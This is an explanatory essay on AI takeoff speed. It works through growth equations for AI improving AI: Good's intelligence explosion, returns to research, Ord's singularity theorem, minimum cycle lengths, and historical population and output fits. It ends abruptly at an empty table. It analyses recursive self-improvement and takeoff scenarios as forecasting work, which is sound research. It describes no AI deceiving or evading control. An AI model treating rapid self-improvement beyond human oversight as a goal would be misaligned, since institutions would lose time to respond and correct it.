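# What complexity science can say about the speed of an AI takeoff

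## What takeoff speed means and which numbers describe growth

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable than them. Takeoff speed means how long this transition takes. Forecasts range from days to decades, and much of the disagreement is about how the pace of AI research will change once AI systems do the research themselves.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the idea its best-known form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably"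 follow.

An explosion is less certain than he thought. Even if each machine can build a better successor, the successor may be only slightly better, or may take a long time to build. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink too quickly from one round to the next. Suppose the first redesign brings a 10% improvement, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on forever. The machine would never become more than about 21% better than it was at the start.

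An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating progress in AI, caused by AI improving AI, but definitions vary in how fast that progress must be. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, require that years of advances shrink into months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) requires only exponential growth in capabilities. This is a much weaker condition, since computer chips improved exponentially for decades and nobody called that an explosion. According to the same study, many researchers reject the whole notion. A takeoff could also happen without an intelligence explosion, through people buying more chips and having better ideas at their usual pace. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AI improving AI as a possible "explosive" route from human-level to superhuman systems, particularly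 if the systems can improve themselves without human help over a wide range of capabilities.

### Three loops and three kinds of suddenness

AI can improve AI through several feedback loops, and their delays differ greatly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops by what each one improves.

In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, data and the adjustments that developers make after training. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, although fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done at firms such as NVIDIA, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Factories must then adopt the new designs and produce a stock of chips, which takes many months. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials, build more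 factories and run them. A new chip factory takes years to build. This loop overlaps with the wider economy, since a factory needs power, transport and mines, so the evidence on economic growth applies most directly to it.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data on how they do it. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once. A takeoff that runs on software alone could therefore be much more abrupt than one that requires new buildings. If the software loop is weak, a takeoff could still happen through the other two loops. It would start slowly but might become very fast.

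"Abrupt" is ambiguous, and for years people have argued while meaning different things by it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI, his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. People usually don't specify exactly what has to have happened by the end of that time.

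The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead defined takeoff speed by the growth rate. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. So a "slow" takeoff may still be the fastest economic boom in history, but it gives some warning.

A third approach compares progress with its earlier trend. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online catalogue of these definitions, takes this one from Katja Grace, who studied sudden jumps in the history of technology. Grace counts a discontinuity when one advance pushes some measure well above its earlier trend, and she measures the jump by how many years of ordinary progress would have produced the same gain. Choosing the trend is difficult. Technology advanced much faster between 1800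 and 1900 than in the century before, so anyone who extrapolated from the 1700s would have been surprised by a change that took decades.

These three properties don't always occur together. An economy that doubled every month would grow a thousandfold in ten months with no rise in its growth rate. A single leap worth thirty years of progress, followed by a return to the old pace, would be only a jump off the trend. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that smooth takeoffs may be faster than sharp ones, because in a smooth takeoff AI is already contributing to AI development along the way, whereas a sharp one tends to mean that nobody applied AI seriously to the task until late. The growth exponents below mostly concern the second property, a rising growth rate. Converting them to calendar time also requires the starting pace and the length of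 each turn of the loop.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contributed much to the attempt to replace Good's argument with measured quantities. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identified the key unknown as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is how much additional intelligence one gets by using intelligence to make better minds.

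Yudkowsky began with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Its growth depended on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. The reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same k can therefore produce speeds that differ about a thousandfold, depending on how long one cycle takes. Yudkowsky used the reactor as a simple case to show what sort of number is missing for AI, without claiming that AI resembles uranium.

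He then sketched what different values of k would mean for AI. If k is below 1, the easy improvements soon run out and self-improvement stalls. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds gradually to the growth of a world economy much larger than any single system. If k is far above 1 and the cycles are short, one system quickly gets far ahead of everyone else.

The historical cases Yudkowsky collected show different returns on investment. In chess, exponentially more computing power brought only a linear rise in playing strength. Intel spent exponentially more on research, but the performance of its chips rose faster than the spending. Human evolution shows no sign that each step in brainpower took ten times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all these cases, and that each records the return on one kind of investment under one set of conditions. He asked for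 explicit curves of return on investment, precise enough to be refuted by historical evidence.

Complexity science is one place to look for such curves. It studies systems such as cities, ecosystems and markets, whose behaviour depends on how their many parts affect one another. Researchers in the field measure how a system's output changes with its size, and they look for thresholds at which a small change in conditions makes a system amplify disturbances instead of damping them. An epidemic, for example, spreads when each case causes more than one further case. An AI company with millions of AI researchers running on shared chips, each building on the others' results, would be a system of this kind, but it might not follow the same laws.

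Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the epidemic threshold to AI research. His reproduction number compares the extra research productivity from an AI improvement with the rate at which further improvements get harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In his basic model, more chips or more researchers speed up progress without changing the number. Fast progress therefore does not show that AI progress has become self-amplifying, and progress may look ordinary for a while after the number passes 1. The number can also exceed 1 for a group of laboratories that learn from one another even when it is below 1 for each laboratory alone. Burtsev offers his numerical scenarios as illustrations of the mechanism and assigns them no probabilities.

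### The growth equations

A power law relates two quantities by a fixed exponent:

y = c × x^b

Here x might be the size of a city or a research team, y its output, c a constant that sets the scale, and b the exponent. When x doubles, y is multiplied by 2^b, which is 2 for b = 1, about 2.2 for b = 1.15, and about 1.7 for b = 0.75.

Economists usually use elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. In a power law, the elasticity equals the exponent b at every size, so exponents from complexity science are directly comparable with elasticities from economics.

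The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. At a steady growth rate it is about 70 divided by the percentage rate, so 7% a year means doubling in ten years. If the growth rate is changing, the doubling time changes with it, and the way it changes is what a growth exponent describes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation that most recent models share:

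dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the level of the technology, t is time, and dA/dt is how much A gains per unit of time. The constant k, which is different from the k of the nuclear pile, sets the pace. The growth exponent r sets the shape of the curve, because it determines how strongly the present level of technology feeds into further gains. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

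| Growth exponent r | Shape of growth | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 2 times as long |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | exponential | the same |
| 1.2 | hyperbolic | 0.87 times as long |
| 2 | hyperbolic | half as long |

Above r = 1, doubling times shrink so fast that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, where the model must fail. Below r = 1, growth continues but falls further and further behind an exponential.

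Nobody can observe r for a fully automated AI laboratory, since none exists. Forecasters instead build it up from quantities that can be estimated for human research, using an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research labour (many papers write L), and δ is a constant for researcher productivity. The duplication exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating one another's work or getting in one another's way. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The difficulty exponent β describes how ideas get harder to find as technology improves. At β = 0.5, once the technology is a hundred times better, the same research effort produces a tenth of the percentage growth it did before.

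With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, technology's percentage growth therefore keeps falling. It stays steady only if research labour keeps growing, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. Each doubling of research effort brings λ/β doublings of technology, which is why this ratio is called the returns to research.

Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Let A be the efficiency of the AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the amount of computing power, research labour is

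R = C × A

and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Since C does not change, δ × C^λ is just a constant, and the result is the simple growth equation again, with

r = 1 + λ − β

So r exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Intuitively, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, and the doubled workforce produces λ/β further doublings. If λ/β is more than 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

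Both the returns to research and the growth exponent show whether growth accelerates, but the returns alone don't show how sharply. In one invented case, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so the returns are 1.5, the growth exponent is 1.2, and each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. In another, λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, so the returns are again 1.5, but the exponent is only 1.1 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues, like several others, use the letter r for the returns to research, so an r of 1.5 in their notation does not mean a growth exponent of 1.5.

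The derivation also leaves a lot out. Ord points out that because the model covers gains in efficiency rather than intelligence, it describes an explosion of labour, with ever more workers of the same ability. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter. Other omissions would make growth slower. Of the four frictions that Chan and colleagues list, the equation covers only diminishing returns. It omits the computing power and data that research uses, the tasks that are hard to automate, and the processes that take time, such as long training runs. Any of these could stall a laboratory even if its λ/β were well above 1.

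### Whether the numbers carry over to AI

Most of the measured exponents come from cities, patents, factories and national economies. A few come from AI research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the returns to research, based on past progress in three subfields. But people did all or nearly all of the work in every case, and Yudkowsky stressed that the technological progress of known history came from human brains that stayed essentially the same. He compared the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's warning in the 1970s that a statistical regularity observed under one policy may break when the policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour. The remedy is to model the causes of the regularity. Similarly, a trend in chip performance reflects what human engineers achieved per year, and there is little reason to expect the same pace if the engineers become a thousand times faster.

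The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's long-standing opponent in this debate, distrusted such models. He argued that it is easy to invent abstractions about things far from our experience, and safer to rely on those that have already proved useful on familiar subjects. His concern is reasonable, since the quantities that Yudkowsky wanted to model are hard to observe. But relying on past patterns still requires choosing a pattern. Hanson compared the arrival of AI to the beginnings of farming and industry, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in computer chips, and they got different answers.

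We can ask what produced each exponent. The difficulty exponent β mostly reflects the technology. If good chip designs are rare, they are rare for any designer, although a better designer may search more cleverly. The duplication exponent λ depends much more on who does the research. A million copies of one AI model could share results faster than any human profession, or they could all have the same idea at once. We can't tell which from a value of λ estimated in human laboratories.

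## How the growth exponent and the length of each cycle decide the speed

To put a date on a takeoff, one needs to know both the growth exponent and how fast the technology is improving at the start. The solution of the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r combines the two.

Let A₀ be the starting level and g the starting growth rate, so that g = k × A₀^(r−1). Dividing both sides of the equation by A^r, integrating from the start to time t and solving for A gives

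A(t) = A₀ × [1 − (r−1) × g × t]^(−1/(r−1))

For r above 1, the expression in square brackets begins at 1 and falls steadily. When it reaches zero, A is infinite. The singular date is therefore

t* = 1 / ((r−1) × g)

Doubling the starting growth rate, g, halves the wait, and so does doubling the amount by which r exceeds 1. If a technology now doubles once a year, g is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), and the waiting times are as follows.

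| Growth exponent r | Years to a 10-fold gain | Years to a 1,000-fold gain | Years to a millionfold gain | Years to infinity (t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 88 | 2,900 | never |
| 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 20 | never |
| 1.1 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 14.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the technology can improve only a thousandfold before it hits some limit, it gets there in 7.2 years with an exponent of 1.1 and in 10 years with plain exponential growth. The difference is modest, even though the first curve reaches infinity in finite time. At r = 2, going from 500 to 1,000 times the starting level takes about half a day. It is hard to imagine anyone training, testing and installing a new AI system in that time, so the equation has probably stopped describing a real laboratory well before then.

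The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked through the same equation to see under what conditions it produces a singularity, a word popularized by the writer Vernor Vinge. He was surprised to find that an exponent of 2 was enough. Lowering the exponent towards 1 delayed the singularity more and more, but it disappeared only when the exponent was exactly 1.

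In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) used the solution to make an illustrative forecast. He assumed that processor performance doubles every 18 months and that human intelligence starts a hundred times ahead of machine intelligence, so machines catch up in about ten years. He then replaced the human engineer's fixed intelligence in his equation with the AI's own level, which makes r equal to 2, and the model reaches infinity 2.2 years later. The size of the initial gap has little effect on the date, since a tenfold error would move it by less than five years. But the forecast also depends on r = 2, and he points out that the present trend cannot confirm this, because any assumed link between intelligence and growth can fit today's growth rate with a suitable constant. We can get g from the present growth rate,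 but to learn r we would have to watch that rate change as AI takes over more of the research.

### Where an exponent of 2 could come from

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) had earlier described a mechanism in which computers produce knowledge and knowledge improves computers. If total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge, and knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date.

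Moravec had started from a stronger assumption, that every new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed. This would be true of a faster sorting algorithm and a better transistor, because each multiplies the benefit of the other. He then called the assumption too optimistic, since many discoveries make older ones obsolete.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) presents an earlier model that includes money. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, imagined a research community of people and machines. A fixed yearly budget buys more machines, and computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the size of the community. He assumed that human researchers double computing power per dollar every four years, so a community twice as large would double it every two years. Once machines greatly outnumber people, his equations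 approximate the growth equation with r = 2.

Solomonoff's model reaches infinity after 4.6 years if the first year's budget buys machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because improvement in the machines soon matters more than the money.

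Solomonoff didn't expect growth to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations break down, and his own required computing costs to keep falling through technologies that nobody had discovered. He thought a hundredfold gain was very likely within the 11 years of his middle case. Even that gain requires the equations to hold until shortly before the singular date. In them, the community is only ten times its original size about 14 months before that date, and it reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before it.

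### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

All these models with a singular date share a feature that Ord traces to the choice of equation. If the speed of improvement is a power of A, then any growth faster than exponential must reach infinity at a finite date. He therefore replaced A^r with an arbitrary function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times over the whole climb gives

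t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A singular date exists if this integral converges, meaning it has a finite value, and f stays positive as A grows. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = kA^r with r above 1, the integral gives the formula for t* above.

For f(A) = A log A the integral diverges, so A stays finite at every date. The growth rate is log A, which rises in proportion to the number of doublings since A was 1. Successive doublings therefore take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of some unit of time. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. By contrast, doublings that take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all finish within two units. Technology growing under A log A still outgrows every exponential, because its number of zeros doubles at regular intervals. It might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. *From AGI to ASI* restricts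 true singularities to hyperbolic growth. That is too narrow, because Ord shows that A × (log A)² also reaches infinity in finite time, along a curve that is not a hyperbola.

A growth rate like A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. According to Ord, Kurzweil justified the form in the same way. He also liked that it never reaches infinity, since he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. But the form lies in a very narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back, and a little duplication of research would make growth slower than exponential.

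The strip matters more for measurement. At any given level, the local exponent of A log A is 1 + 1/log A. With a million researchers the exponent is about 1.07, and it falls towards 1 as the number rises. An economist who measured an exponent of 1.07 over a few years might conclude that a singularity lay ahead, but the same data would also fit A log A, which doesn't produce one. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can be evidence for or against a singularity but can't settle whether one will occur, because the blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity.

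### Improvement in separate cycles

In a differential equation, every gain in capability speeds up research immediately. But a better training method speeds up research only after somebody has trained a model with it and put the model to work. Until then, the AIs doing the research are no better than before, so capability should rise in steps. A continuous model can still work if the steps are short. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, and Ord notes that continuous models describe this well enough. AI research cycles are much longer and can last months or years.

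He therefore tracks two sequences. One gives the level of the technology after each turn of the loop, where turn n adds a gain ΔAₙ. The other gives the generation time Tₙ, which is how long turn n takes. His Singularity Theorem states that A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

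The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of turns can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed ceiling however many turns there are. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many turns finish before a certain date, and A passes every level by then.

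Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of Solomonoff's idea. Suppose that AIs doing research need 2 years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after it half a year, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years. This series is Ord's retelling, and the 1985 paper contains only the equations with a budget. Halving is faster than the theorem requires. If the first turn took a year and turn n took 1/n² years, infinitely many turns would fit into about 1.6 years. If turn n took 1/n years, the total would be infinite, although the first hundred turns would take only about 5.2 years.

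A singularity requires both conditions, however strongly one of them is met. Suppose the turns take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on of a year, and each turn multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048. The fourth turn ends a little after two years and leaves A with more than 600 digits, but there is never a singularity. Now suppose turn n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. Both conditions hold, so there is a singularity, but it arrives after about a century, and in the first 50 years A rises only from 1 to about 70. Ord uses these two cases to show how sharp the border is. They also show that a finite singular date is a poor guide to whether a takeoff would be fast.

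Forecasters often quote doubling times, which mix the length of a turn with the size of its gain:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain factor per turn)

A one-month turn that doubles A and a two-month turn that quadruples it both give a doubling time of one month. If turns always last three months but multiply A first by 2, then by 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days, and would keep falling towards zero if the pattern continued. The theorem still rules out a singularity, because the generation time stays at three months. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

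### If a cycle can only get so short

A minimum cycle length rules out a singularity and, together with the gain per cycle, limits annual growth. If each cycle doubles the technology's performance and takes at least three months, at most four cycles fit in a year and the technology can improve at most 16-fold. If the minimum is one month, twelve cycles fit and the limit is 4,096-fold. The gain per cycle matters just as much, since twelve monthly cycles at 10% each produce only about a threefold improvement.

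Burtsev gets a similar limit from a model with a fixed delay before an improvement returns as better research. More chips or researchers can speed up the amplification only toward a limit, at which a small gain multiplies by his reproduction number once per delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a three-month delay, the limit is about fivefold growth a year. Halving the delay would raise it to about 26-fold.

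Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on how short each cycle can get, because the loops that improve AI as a whole include slow steps. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips may take decades, and improving the methods for the main training run takes months. AI can redesign its scaffold in seconds, where the scaffold is the software that gives a model its prompts and tools. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research, and he expects such gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

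AI could also shorten the slow steps. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this for training. A developer who has doubled the efficiency of training can use the gain to train a more capable model, or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's rough central estimate is that, leaving retraining aside, AI software must double in efficiency five times before the pace of progress doubles. If that takes N doublings, the growth exponent is r = 1 + 1/N, so five doublings give r = 1.2. Including retraining adds one more doubling, which goes into shorter training runs, and r falls only to about 1.17. In an extreme case where one doubling is enough without retraining, r falls from 2 to 1.5. Retraining therefore lowers r most in the fastest explosions, but r stays above 1, so progress still accelerates.

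In that calculation, companies have been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while a training run still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. The table gives the number of months until the model reaches infinity.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | Equivalent r | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
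|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.23 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The figures without retraining are close to those from the formula for t* (8.7, 5.2 and 1.1 months), so the simple equation works well when nothing delays the feedback. Adding retraining, with a first run of 100 days, makes the climb more than three times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. It describes this analysis as rough and has limited confidence in it.

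This weakens the case for a high floor, but it doesn't refute Ord. The model reaches infinity because it lets training speed up without limit, which is the point in dispute. Cutting a training run from 90 days to one day would use up a 90-fold gain in efficiency that could have gone into better models. It would also require computers to do most of the training in parallel, and Forethought accepts that retraining could cause much longer delays if they can't. Some floor must exist, but Ord's argument relies on examples of slow steps rather than a measured minimum, so it doesn't settle whether the floor is three months or one day.

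The height of the floor also makes only a modest difference to the first thousandfold gain. Without a floor, doublings that take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on reach a thousandfold improvement just before the end of year 4. A one-month floor delays this to 4.3 years, and a three-month floor to 5.3. If every doubling took two years, the same gain would take 20. So the floor removes the singularity but leaves most of the acceleration. The delay is longer for larger gains. A millionfold gain takes 7.8 years with the three-month floor and just under 4 without one.

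### From human speed to a plateau

Ord combines these pieces into a trajectory he finds plausible. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, the cycles get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, progress becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Eventually the possible improvements run out and progress levels off.

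Growth at machine speed is exponential only if each cycle improves the technology by the same percentage, and there is no particular reason why it should. If the returns to research are above 1, the percentage rises from cycle to cycle, and growth stays faster than exponential even with a fixed cycle length. If they are below 1, growth becomes slower than exponential. A forecast therefore needs estimates of both the returns to research and the minimum cycle length.

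The plateau could also lie well below the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several lower ceilings that could stop an explosion: the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best possible neural network may use its chips poorly, and the training data may lack whole areas of knowledge. In Burtsev's model, the feedback weakens before capability reaches its ceiling because improvements become harder faster than the gains can compensate, but a new kind of AI design might raise the ceiling and restart the process.

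Progress can be dangerously fast without becoming infinite on some finite date. Suppose that a measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on. Ord points out that this pattern has no such date. After twelve months, however, the measure would have risen about 310-fold. Growth rates do not have to keep rising, either. If automation made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, and institutions would have a tenth of the time to respond. Ord told Wiblin (2026) in a podcast interview that AI improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

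### What the curve measures

A stands for the level of the technology, but intelligence has no single natural scale, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. Computing efficiency comes close to having one, since doubling it means doing the same work on half the chips.

Ord's example is chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players. But Elo is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of beating another player. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially. So the previous section's claim that exponentially more computing power produced only a linear rise in strength depends partly on measuring strength in Elo.

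Changing the scale also changes the growth exponent. If A follows the growth equation with exponent r, then A² follows it with exponent 1 + (r−1)/2. Squaring A therefore turns an r of 1.2 into 1.1, and taking its square root turns it into 1.4. The singular date doesn't change, because the starting growth rate changes by the inverse of the factor applied to r−1. Anyone comparing exponents from two studies should check that both studies measure the same thing, or at least compare the implied dates.

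If a measure grows faster than exponentially, its logarithm may grow exponentially or more slowly, so whether progress is "super-exponential" can depend on the choice of measure. That choice usually doesn't affect whether progress has a singular date, because a quantity that goes to infinity on some date has a logarithm that does so on the same date. Ord shows that this holds for any two measures that can only grow without limit together.

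Some popular measures fail that test. The average time an AI system works before making a mistake goes to infinity as its success rate approaches 100%, but this only means the system has become reliable at one kind of task. Ord thinks the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, behaves somewhat like this. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a given success rate. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of the kind METR tests, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality. Even infinite computing efficiency might leave an AI weak at work that can't be scored automatically, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers.

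## Hyperbolic growth in population and output, and how the forecasts fared

Measuring a growth exponent requires a record long enough to show the growth rate changing as the quantity grows. The longest such records are of world population and world output, which both tended to grow faster as they got larger for most of history. Several researchers have fitted the growth equation to these records and calculated singular dates. The first of these dates, 13 November 2026, has passed.

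It comes from a paper that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published in *Science* in 1960. They collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted the curve

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is the solution of the growth equation with r = 2.01, so the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to population, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains before the singular date. The curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average, and the date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. His paper argued for bringing births down.

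### More people, more ideas

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills. Von Foerster's group thought people were different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature. The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a model of technology in 1993. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, set out its three assumptions:

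- Output per person stays at subsistence level, because better technology leads to more people and not to richer ones.
- Output is proportional to (A × L)^(1−α), where A is technology, L is population and α lies between 0 and 1. Doubling the population alone therefore less than doubles output.
- Technology grows as dA/dt = B × L × A, where B is a constant. More people have more ideas, and new ideas build on old ones.

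Under the first two assumptions, the population that technology can support is proportional to A^((1−α)/α). Adding the third gives

dL/dt = ((1−α)/α) × B × L²

which is the growth equation with r = 2. Kremer compared this with population estimates going back to 1 million BCE and found that the growth rate did rise roughly in line with population. The model also implies that among regions cut off from one another, the more populous ones should have advanced faster. This matches the differences between Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The regional test depends less on ancient head counts, but it has only four cases.

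Kremer's third assumption leaves out duplicated research and ideas getting harder to find. If Jones's research equation replaces it, the exponent becomes

r = 1 + λ − β/m

where m is the percentage rise in population that follows a 1% rise in technology. For AI software running on a fixed stock of chips, m is 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. For most of history, m depended on farming and on how many children survived. So even a perfectly measured r for the human past would not be the r for AI.

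### Later fits

Johansen and Sornette fitted United Nations population estimates for the years 0 to 1998. A plain power law gave a singular date of 2078. Adding waves that get shorter as the date approaches improved the fit and moved the date to about 2052. A related formula gave a singular date of 2053 for the Dow Jones share index. The agreement between the two dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they reached the second after discarding most of the candidate fits for having some parameters outside the range they considered reasonable.

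*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) models world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and allows for random shocks such as epidemics. Roodman's less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), shows how much those shocks matter. Among 20 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median explosion date is 2047.

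| Fit | Data | Growth exponent r | Singular date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | population, about 2,000 years | 2.01 | 2026 ± 5.5 |
| Kremer | population since 1 million BCE | about 2 | – |
| Johansen and Sornette, plain | population, 0–1998 | 1.53 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with waves | population, 0–1998 | 1.74 | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman | output, 10,000 BCE–2019 | 1.55 | 2047 ± 16 |

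An exponent near 2 for population is compatible with one near 1.5 for output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that output rose roughly as the square of population between the years 1 and 1973, and squaring a quantity that grows with exponent 2 gives one that grows with exponent 1.5. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, find the same pair of exponents as part of a theory they also apply to patents. They add that their model reaches infinity only if time is continuous, and never does if it advances in separate steps.

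The disagreement among the population fits is more of a problem. Fits to much the same history give exponents from 1.53 to 2.01 and dates half a century apart. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the 1960 equation, points out that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson saw a series of jumps in the growth rate over the same history. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each period, and it grew about a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before.

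Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put the current doubling time at 15 years. If each growth mode doubled exactly 100 times as fast as the one before, the farming economy would have doubled about every 1,500 years and the hunting economy about every 150,000, and the next mode would double about every eight weeks. In 1998 he expected the next mode to start within about 50 years and to have a doubling time between one month and four years. By 2000 he was suggesting a doubling time of days and a start within a century, though he said the evidence for this was weak.

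If growth becomes a hundred times faster after output rises 300-fold, the average exponent is about 1.8. Roodman points out that if such revolutions kept coming, they too would lead to a singularity. But the two accounts imply very different warning times. With Roodman's exponent of 1.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the last, so a four-year doubling is followed by doublings of about three, two and one years. That is always a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because the economy completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. A switch from doubling every 15 years to doubling every eight weeks could skip the doublings of intermediate length.

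From his fit, Hanson also estimated that farming largely replaced hunting, which made that transition sharp, while industry worked alongside farming, which made the later transition smoother. By analogy, AI that replaces human work would bring a sharper change than AI that still needs people for part of it, although two past transitions are very little evidence for this.

### How the population forecast failed

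The 1960 equation predicted population well for about 30 years. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who says the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts. The population was slightly ahead of the equation's predictions.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
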